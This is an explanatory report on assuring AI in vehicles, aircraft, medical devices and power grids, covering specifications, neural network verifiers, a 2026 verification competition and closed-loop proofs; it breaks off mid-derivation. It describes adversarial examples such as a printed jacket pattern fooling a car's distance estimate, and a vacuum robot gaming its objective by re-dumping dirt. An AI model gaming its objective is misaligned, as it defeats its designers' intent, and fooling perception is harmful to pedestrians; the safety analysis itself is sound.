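# Verification, validity, security and control of AI in vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and power grids

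## The four questions, and why failure costs more in these systems

Verification, validity, security and control are four problems that engineers must solve before they can rely on artificial intelligence in machinery that can hurt people. This report covers road vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and electric power grids. All four now contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network is a large mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment.

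The four-part division is about a decade old. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists the ways an AI system may fail to do what its builders intend and matches each to an area of research. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do under stated assumptions about its surroundings. The paper's question for verification is "Did I build the system right?" Validity is the fit between the specification and what people need in the real world, and its question is "Did I build the right system?" Control is the ability of people, or of simpler automatic safeguards, to limit, correct or stop a system in operation. Its question is "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Security is protection against deliberate manipulation by people with no right to interfere.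 The paper defines security but gives no question for it; a suitable one is "Can somebody else make it go wrong?"

The software engineer Barry Boehm was using nearly the same questions for verification and validity by 1984, well before the paper. The paper added a public argument that AI needed all four questions, and it brought that argument to a large audience. It was the basis for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which has gathered more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind.

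### What a verified claim promises

A verification theorem, in the general form given by Russell and colleagues, states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. If the environment violates φ, the theorem no longer guarantees ψ.

Suppose a carmaker builds an automatic brake for city driving. A neural network estimates, from camera images, the distance to a pedestrian standing in the road. A simple rule applies full braking as soon as the estimate falls to 20 metres. The requirement ψ is that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. The assumptions φ are these:

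- the car travels at no more than 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h);
- the brakes take at most 0.3 seconds to respond, and then slow the car by at least 7 metres per second every second, as on a dry road;
- the pedestrian comes into view well before the 20-metre mark, and the network's estimate is never wrong by more than one metre.

The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking, or *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. Here that is 14 × 0.3 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 4.2 + 14 = 18.2 metres. In the worst case the estimate is a metre too long, so the brakes come on at 19 metres and the car stops with 80 centimetres to spare. This shows that ψ follows from φ without a test drive.

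If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 metres per second each second, it needs 28.7 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this road because φ is false there. Engineers handle this by declaring an operating domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, patients, grid states) in which they consider a system fit for use. This car's operating domain would include "dry roads only".

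The assumption about the network is harder to defend than the one about the road. Brake performance depends on physics, and engineers can measure it on a test track. The claim that the network is never wrong by more than one metre covers every image the camera could produce inside the operating domain, but the evidence for it comes from a finite set of images. If the carmaker trained the network on images taken in summer daylight and the car encounters someone in a dark coat at dusk in December, the error may be far larger. Such a difference between the training data and what the system meets in use is called distribution shift. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, points out that in medicine each new patient might lie outside the data used to train a clinical system.

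The theorem can also hold and still be of little use, because ψ is the wrong requirement. It concerns only pedestrians, so a car that makes an emergency stop for every shadow and plastic bag satisfies it, as does a car that never leaves the garage. Russell and colleagues borrow another example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and clean it up again forever. The designers should have specified a clean floor rather than the amount of dirt to clean up.

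There is also a mixed case, in which a flawed requirement looks harmless until an assumption fails. Suppose the carmaker had also assumed in φ that drivers behind keep a safe gap. While they do, a needless emergency stop is an annoyance. When a lorry is following too closely, the same stop still meets ψ but causes a crash.

No proof can show that a specification captures "desirable" behaviour because, as Russell and colleagues note, there is no separate formal statement of desirable behaviour to prove it against. Validation, the work of checking that fit, therefore has to rely on trials, field records, accident investigations and debate among people who know the setting.

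Security matters in this example because somebody may want the brake to fail. An adversarial example is an input that a person has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a learned component gives a wrong output. A printed pattern on a jacket might change the network's estimate from 20 metres to 60, which makes φ false. Rain can also make φ false, but an attacker searches for the worst case, so an error that occurs once in ten million ordinary images is still dangerous if someone can find it and print it. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop complained that much research on image attacks studies only small, mathematically bounded changes to pixels, while the disturbances met in practice include fog, rain and physical changes to the scene. An attacker might instead tamper with the software update.

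The driver has little time to take control, because the car covers those 20 metres in 1.4 seconds. They may be able to cancel a false stop by pressing the accelerator, but have little chance of noticing a missed one and braking in time. The carmaker could therefore add a runtime safeguard, a simpler and separately checked mechanism that monitors the system and overrides it when a safety limit is near. One example is a radar that triggers the brakes whenever something solid is too close. The carmaker could also keep the power to switch the feature off in every car it has sold, but that would only protect pedestrians in later incidents.

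The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop analysis applies to all the evidence. Open-loop analysis looks at one output for one input, such as a network's estimate from a single photograph. Closed-loop analysis follows the controller and the physical system as they act on each other over time. When a car brakes, its nose dips and the camera tilts, which changes the next image and therefore the next estimate. A network that does well on photographs can do badly in closed loop, and the reverse also happens, since a single bad estimate may not matter if the next ten are good. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company's account of its own methods, likens open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car.

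### What learned components do today

The most important practical difference between current uses is whether a person decides what to do with the output before it has a physical effect. An advisory component gives that person a warning, forecast or recommendation, while a component that acts directly moves the machine itself.

Waymo's cars are the clearest case of direct action. Learned models turn camera, lidar and radar data into driving decisions with nobody at the wheel, and the company's fleet has covered more than 200 million miles this way. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service was in 14 cities by September. According to Waymo, a separate onboard layer checks each path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. The layer is meant to be a runtime safeguard, but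 it is less clear whether it is one in the strict sense, because Waymo describes it as AI-based and much of a safeguard's value comes from being simple enough to check separately.

Aviation has moved more cautiously. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses ACAS X as its example. ACAS X is the newest standard for the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its predecessor relied on scenarios that engineers had worked out by hand, whereas ACAS X uses weighted risk models that the FAA describes as products of machine learning. It is a borderline case, since its designers computed its decision tables in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters and did not train a neural network on recorded flights. A clearer example is the camera system of the Swiss startup Daedalean, which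 uses a neural network to detect other aircraft and help the single pilot of a small plane. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, called it a modest beginning and reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. Both systems advise the pilot. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that Europe's regulator was still moving towards specific requirements for each area of aviation when developers demonstrated further cockpit systems in Cologne.

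In medicine, the distinction between software that advises and software that acts can be unclear. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient with diabetes has more than mild eye disease, without needing a clinician to interpret the images. The software does not physically act on the patient, but if it wrongly reports a healthy eye, the patient never sees the specialist who might have caught the error, so its report comes close to deciding the patient's care.

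Forecasting is the established use of AI on power grids. Britain's system operator has used solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix in its control room, where staff use such predictions to decide how much reserve generation to hold. A poor forecast usually costs money, but it becomes dangerous when the reserve is too small and something else fails in the same hour.

An advisory role lowers the stakes only if the person checks the output and has enough time and information to disagree with it. Still, it gives regulators a place to start. The FAA proposes to gain experience with learned components in experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would be minor before moving to higher-risk uses.

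### Why failure costs more here

The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a laptop crash or hack may be little more than a nuisance, but that it matters a great deal that an AI system does what people want when it controls a car, an aircraft, a pacemaker or a power grid. Failures in these systems cause more severe harm, and the remedies that people take for granted with consumer devices stop working.

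The most common of those remedies is to try again. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that physical AI has no refresh button and its makers have to deal with the consequences. He was also arguing against rivals who hope to manage with fewer safeguards, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo favours suit Waymo, but his point still holds. A chatbot's wrong answer can stay on a screen until someone spots it. The car in the invented example above allowed 1.4 seconds, and faults on a power grid can spread faster than an operator can read the alarm.

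These systems can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who installs a buggy phone app has at least chosen it, unlike a pedestrian in front of a car or a household that loses power because of a control error two hundred kilometres away. Even for a willing user, the harm depends heavily on the setting. The *Science of Safe AI* participants agreed that the same action can be a small inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. Their example is a robot spilling water in a laboratory versus in the home of a person who needs assistance.

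Cars that run the same software also share its faults, whereas human drivers mostly make different mistakes at different times. The *Science of Safe AI* report contrasts one bad driver with a whole fleet that chooses unsafe actions because of one defect in its decision-making. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites the news site Semafor. If an unusual road layout triggers a fault once in ten million miles, one person could drive for a lifetime and never meet it. A fleet that covers two million miles a week would meet it about every five weeks, and a fleet five times the size would meet it about weekly. An attacker who finds a trick that works on one car can likewise use it across the fleet.

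Copying also has a benefit, because a repair spreads as easily as a fault. One crash can lead to improvements in every car in the fleet, which is not possible with human drivers. But the repair comes only after the fault has appeared, so the benefit depends on how quickly the operator notices the fault and how much harm the first few failures do.

### One in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance on equipment for large passenger aircraft. It classifies failure conditions by the severity of their effects and gives each class an acceptable average probability.

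| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

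The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a surprisingly simple calculation, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, the British authorities certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. Since analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

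The target applies to each failure condition separately, and it rests on round-number guesses about one supersonic airliner. The FAA has kept it because aircraft built under it have proved acceptably safe. The agency also warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Under a separate rule, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

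The other sectors have nothing quite equivalent. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, sets a target failure rate of one in 100 million per hour for its most critical functions, but this covers random hardware failures, not software errors. The medical standard ISO 14971 has manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Grid planners in North America traditionally aim to have supply fall short on no more than one day in ten years, but this target concerns generating capacity and has little bearing on the software that controls it.

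Image classifiers are far less reliable. The National Academies compare the aviation figure with an accuracy of 97.0 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That result comes from a 2019 paper by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le, and it counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. By the stricter measure of the single best guess, the same network scored about 84 per cent. Newer networks do better, but not by nearly the factor required.

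Comparing the two figures takes care, because one is an error rate per image and the other is a rate of disasters per hour. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 3 per cent error rate would make 1,080 of them wrong. Nearly all of those errors would be harmless, because the system averages over many images and most objects in view do not matter. But consecutive images look alike, so errors come in runs, and averaging helps less than it would if the errors were independent. Whatever the right conversion is, it does not turn a 3 per cent error rate per image into one disaster per billion hours. Nor can a developer prove the system meets that rate by running it, because the testing would take longer than the product's lifetime.

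The traditional solution is redundancy. If two independent channels each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and the FAA asks for specific studies to show that they are. Independence is hard to show for learned components, because two networks from different suppliers may have learned from similar photographs and may both fail on the dark coat at dusk. Radar fails for different reasons from a camera, so it is a better backup than a second network that uses the same camera.

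### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Aircraft have flown on software for decades without anyone showing that the software had a one-in-a-billion chance of error. Ordinary code fails because of mistakes already in it, not random wear. The FAA accepts that complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively, so it lets their developers rely instead on a disciplined process, with more rigour where failure would be worse.

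Traceability is central to that process. Engineers start from requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system, then for each item of software, and finally write the code. At every step they explain why the lower level satisfies the higher one. They then test in the reverse order, from the code up to the whole aircraft. In the invented car, the stopping-distance calculation links the line of code that triggers braking at 20 metres to the requirement to stop short of a pedestrian. If a programmer changes 20 to 15, a reviewer can tell exactly which requirement the car will break, and by how much.

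The weights of the network beside that line of code cannot be traced to requirements in this way. If one weight is 0.0312, no requirement calls for that value, and no reviewer can say what would go wrong at 0.0313. The FAA's roadmap describes the traceability links as broken because the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the network's inner workings, or show that those workings cover the requirements above them. Engineers can still trace the code that multiplies and adds the weights, which lets them show that the computer runs the network faithfully but not that the network is any good. Failure analysis is also harder, because the usual method lists the ways each part can fail and follows the consequences, and a network's failure modes may not be identifiable in advance. The FAA's earlier *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* found that existing assurance practices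 do not consider requirements for learning from data.

Training data takes the place of the missing requirements. The National Academies describe the specification for a learned component as a set of examples. Those examples don't specify what the component should do in the cases between and beyond them, which is where distribution shift causes failures. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about unseen cases, of the form "with high probability, the error is below this bound". But Russell and colleagues observed that these guarantees mostly assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data and are independent of one another, and that even then the bound means little without prohibitively large samples. Successive frames from a moving car, for example, are not independent.

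The FAA suggests heavy stress testing of the component, further tests of the system and the aircraft around it, and formal methods suited to learned software. It also narrows the problem by distinguishing "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can examine and approve a single version of learned AI, but the version of a learning AI in flight may differ from the one that was approved. The FAA regards assurance for learning AI as a research problem and expects that it may need new regulations.

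## Proofs about a single neural network

A network that stays fixed after it enters service, which the FAA calls "learned" AI, is an ordinary mathematical function. Engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements, but a program called a neural network verifier can still prove properties of its outputs.

A test evaluates the network on a single combination of input values. If a network has five inputs and an engineer wants to try a thousand values of each, there are 10¹⁵ combinations. Testing them all would take about 32 years at a million tests per second, and the values in between would remain untested. A proof can cover every combination, including those in between. The stopping-distance calculation for the invented car used only the top speed of 14 metres per second, but it also covered every lower speed, because a slower car always stops in a shorter distance.

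An engineer gives a verifier the network, a range for each input (the assumptions φ) and a limit on the outputs (the requirement ψ). The verifier then proves that no input values within these ranges break the limit, finds a counterexample (specific input values that do), or runs out of time.

### Bounding and splitting

The networks that verifiers handle best consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and passes the total *z* through a fixed function. The most common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit:

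ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

If the total is positive, it passes through unchanged and the unit is active. If the total is negative, the output is 0 and the unit is inactive. Without the ReLUs, the network would be one linear formula, whose largest value over a range is easy to find. The ReLUs add a bend to the function wherever a unit switches between active and inactive.

Bound propagation carries the input range forward through the network and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs, *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), where *x* lies between −1 and 1 and the requirement is that *y* is at most 1.5. The simplest version, which uses intervals, goes like this:

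- *x* lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1;
- −*x* also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−*x*) lies between 0 and 1;
- *y* is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is more than 1.5, so it doesn't prove the requirement. It doesn't refute the requirement either, because the true maximum of *y* is 1. The bound is too loose because *y* could only reach 2 if both units produced 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

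The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at *x* = 0. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit contributes nothing, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit contributes nothing, and *y* again lies between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every allowed input, so together they prove the requirement.

In a larger network, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes new bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds prove that the property holds there, and splits the others further. This procedure, called branch and bound, always ends in a proof or a counterexample if given enough time.

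With tighter bounds, a verifier needs fewer splits. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes CROWN, a family of methods that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of giving it a fixed interval. In the example, ReLU(*x*) is never more than (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these lines, *x* cancels and the sum is 1, which proves the requirement without any splitting. The lower lines can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a poor choice gives a looser bound. Slopes of 1 and 0 show only that *y* is at least −1, while equal slopes show that it is at least 0. A variant called α-CROWN tunes the slopes automatically, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound.

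### Why exact answers become expensive

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so a network with *n* of them may need 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verification is NP-complete even for simple properties, so the work required by every known method can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the network. They also reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

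Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. In practice, it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

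Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of these proofs took days, and some runs never finished. By 2026, three tools could solve all 186 problems in the standard version of this test within a limit of about two minutes per problem, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

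### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, which the organisers ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, called benchmarks. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an unresolved instance earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

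| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
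| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved 94 per cent of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A manufacturer can't assume the same rate for its own networks, because researchers had proposed the benchmarks with these tools in mind and entrants voted on which ones to include in the main track. Entrants could also tune their tools to each benchmark, which the organisers would like to reduce.

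Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which did most of the work. Vibecheck came within 3 per cent of the winner's score, made no mistakes, and beat tools that specialists had developed over many years. Bak also co-wrote the competition report, but the organisers' machines scored every tool in the same way.

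A false proof is a more serious error than an invalid counterexample, because it could put a faulty network into service, while an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time. Most of Agate's 955 errors came from a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's errors look similar, because on one benchmark its 573 valid counterexamples and 86 wrong answers add up to nearly the 662 counterexamples that the leading tools found.

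SobolBox searches a large sample of inputs and may declare a property true if it finds no violation, a verdict that its developer describes as unsound. Both of its errors came on a benchmark where it reported more proofs and fewer counterexamples than the leading tools, so it probably made the more dangerous kind of mistake and missed violations that they found.

### Power grids, aircraft parts and traffic signs

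One of the benchmarks closest to practice concerns AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while keeping every voltage and power line within its limits. Conventional solvers are slow, so researchers train networks to imitate them. The verifier has to show that, when demand varies around a known case, the network's answer never violates the constraints on power balance, line loads, generator output and voltage by more than a set tolerance. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples to six.

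The proposers had chosen variations and tolerances for which a simple search found no violation. The 62 proofs therefore show that verifiers can handle such networks, but they provide little evidence of how often learned grid models respect their limits.

Giraud and colleagues addressed that second problem by making verification part of training. They built models of grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. During training, they used CROWN to compute an upper bound on the worst violation for any demand between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value, and penalised the neural network for it. Afterwards, they ran the full verifier repeatedly to check whether a violation could exceed a threshold, halving the remaining interval each time until they had a certified upper bound.

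For networks that predict generator settings, the penalty cut the certified worst violation of generator power limits by at least 55 per cent. The worst violation of generator voltage limits fell to at most 0.1 per unit, or 10 per cent of nominal voltage, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first verification of all operating limits for large models of this kind. The verification gives a certified ceiling on each violation but does not prove that no violation occurs. Grid operators usually let voltage vary by only 5 to 10 per cent, so exceeding the limit by another 10 per cent would be serious. However, an operator who knows the ceiling can allow for it by setting tighter limits inside the model.

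The study also found a trade-off between accuracy and ease of proof. Networks that predict generator settings need a conventional solver to calculate the rest of the grid's state. The solver guarantees that supply matches demand, but the verifier cannot analyze its repeated calculations, so line loads and most voltages remain unverified. Other networks predict every voltage directly and run at least 6,780 times faster than the usual method. The verifier can check them against every limit, but their predictions leave small mismatches between supply and demand.

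Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied a benchmark of small networks that use recent sensor readings to estimate how long a component will last. The properties to be checked are realistic. Some require the estimate to stay stable when readings are off by 5 to 40 per cent, some require it to move in the expected direction when readings shift, and others require it to fall within a given range for given readings. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17. A developer would want to find defects like those 17 before certification.

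The traffic-sign results were much worse. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timişoara trained three compact networks to recognise German signs, and the best was right on 96 per cent of test images. They then specified that the answer should not change when every pixel varies by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps. No tool proved any of the 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and left the other nine open. A test score of 96 per cent evidently gives little information about how the network behaves when an image changes slightly.

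None of the benchmarks comes from a medical device. The closest one uses small networks that screen questions to chatbots, including medical ones, and the task is to determine whether rewording a question can change its classification.

### How far the proofs reach

The main obstacle to a proof is the number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive within the input range. If the input can change only slightly, most ReLUs stay active or stay inactive, and the verifier has few cases to check separately. A large number of weights does not by itself prevent a proof. The competition included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties.

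This is why the proofs about images cover such small changes. In a benchmark on indoor robots, four tools proved 93 of 100 properties about a moving camera, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. The invented car, travelling at 14 metres per second, covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

Vision transformers, the architecture behind many recent image systems, are harder to verify because they combine more kinds of nonlinear function. The competition used tiny ones, with about 70,000 weights and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They were right about 60 per cent of the time, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 instances with brightness changes of one step in 255. The smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced the architecture has 86 million weights.

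Companies rarely publish the size of the perception models in their vehicles, so it is easier to compare inputs than weights. A two-megapixel colour camera produces six million numbers per frame, while the small transformers take 3,072, and a self-driving car combines several cameras with lidar and radar. The largest input in the competition was 1.2 million numbers, for another Collins Aerospace network, and the leading tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties. The competition also included a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, but its proposers had replaced its core with a much smaller network and cut the image to 52 by 52 pixels.

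Researchers can train image networks to be easier to verify, as Giraud and colleagues did with power-grid networks, but this often reduces accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained such networks to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to 2 steps in 255, a network classified 84 per cent of the original images correctly, and a verifier could prove 66 per cent safe from any such change. For 8 steps, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

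Another response is to divide the network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proves a range for the output of one part, then assumes that range for the input to the next, refining it if it is too loose. This reduces the memory the verifier needs. On seven networks and 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading tools. The gain is large, but a full-sized transformer is more than a thousand times the size of the small ones.

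### When the verifier is wrong

Programs that verify neural networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round each result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two chips that add the same weights in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail on one of them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that developers of safety-critical systems must prove the software implementation correct before they deploy it.

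Until 2026 the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now run each counterexample through one fixed version of the software, and the input must satisfy the original conditions exactly. If the output misses the threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reports a proof.

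The language engineers used to state properties was also part of the problem. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), who include developers of several verifiers, criticise the standard format, VNN-LIB 1.0, for how little it could express. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add that VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise grammar, so tools adopted incompatible versions of it, and no way to specify the type of number that the network uses. The format also allowed only one network per problem, so engineers with several had to merge them first and therefore verified a different file from the one they deployed.

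Version 2.0 fixes these faults and gives each statement an exact mathematical meaning, which Roy and colleagues checked with the proof assistant Agda. But that meaning depends on ONNX, the usual file format for neural networks, which has no formal definition yet.

Verifiers also have bugs, and false proofs are hard to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but outsiders cannot check a verdict of "proved" that comes without supporting evidence. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers counted all 200 as correct because nobody had produced a counterexample. ACT may be better at this task, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose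 unsound tools. To catch such tools, the competition includes another benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the winner's only wrong answer was on that benchmark.

A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the half of the worked example where *x* is between 0 and 1, *y* = *x*. A violation would need *x* to be at least 1.5, but the input range limits *x* to at most 1. Adding these two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction like this one. A full proof consists of the splits and the weights for each final case. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right.

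Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The competition's organisers want to eventually require proofs from all tools. Proofs matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers, because they let a user trust a result without trusting the code that produced it.

### Small pixel changes and safe driving

A correct proof can still be about the wrong property. Most image benchmarks test local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when the pixels of a particular photograph change slightly. Researchers favour this property partly because it is easy to write down without defining what a pedestrian looks like. Nobody can write a formula over six million pixel values that is true exactly when a pedestrian is standing in the road. Grid models do not have this difficulty, because their inputs are measured quantities and engineers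 already know the limits.

Local robustness is a weak proxy for safe driving. A proof about one photograph does not extend to the next frame. A network can also be robust and wrong, since if it overlooks the person in a dark coat, it may still overlook them under every small change to the image. Benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from images that the network classifies correctly, but a car on the road has no correct labels to check against. Rain and fog, which the *Science of Safe AI* participants wanted researchers to study, change an image by far more than a few steps of brightness. Some counterexamples are also harmless, because a car should brake whether the network labels the figure ahead a pedestrian or a cyclist.

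Verification researchers have started to respond by describing changes in terms of the scene. One benchmark from Stony Brook tests a property close to the invented car's assumption about distance. It connects a network that draws a road image with a vehicle at a requested distance to a network that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance as that distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings vary. The leading tools proved eight of the 21 instances, refuted 12 and left one open.

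A similar benchmark covers a camera-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, with the aircraft's position and heading among the inputs. The leading tools proved 59 of its 60 instances. Because only four or five inputs vary, a verifier can cover much larger changes in the image than it could by varying individual pixels. But the proof applies only to images that the first network can generate, and engineers still need real photographs to check how closely these images match what the camera will record, for example on a wet taxiway.

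## Proofs about the whole system in motion

A network can pass every check on its individual outputs and still steer an aircraft into a collision. One standard test for collision-avoidance networks requires the network to order a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Suppose it orders a left turn, then a right turn a second later, when the geometry has shifted slightly, and then another left. Each output passes the test, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft keeps flying towards the other one. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the network and the aircraft's motion together, in closed loop.

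### A lookup table in 45 networks

Researchers mostly study this problem on ACAS Xu, whose prototype networks Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. ACAS Xu is designed to keep a drone (the ownship) from colliding with another aircraft (the intruder), which may or may not carry the same equipment. Once a second, it takes in the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and its own previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

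Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the lookup tables holding the system's precomputed advisories take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which together take up about 3 megabytes, to imitate the tables. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time until vertical separation is lost.

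The proof must rule out a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally.

### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system can reach from a given set of starting states. A state is the list of numbers that describes an encounter at one moment, such as positions, headings and speeds. If π(*x*) is the network's advisory in state *x*, and *f* gives the state one second later under the laws of motion, then one step of the closed loop is

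*x*′ = *f*(*x*, π(*x*))

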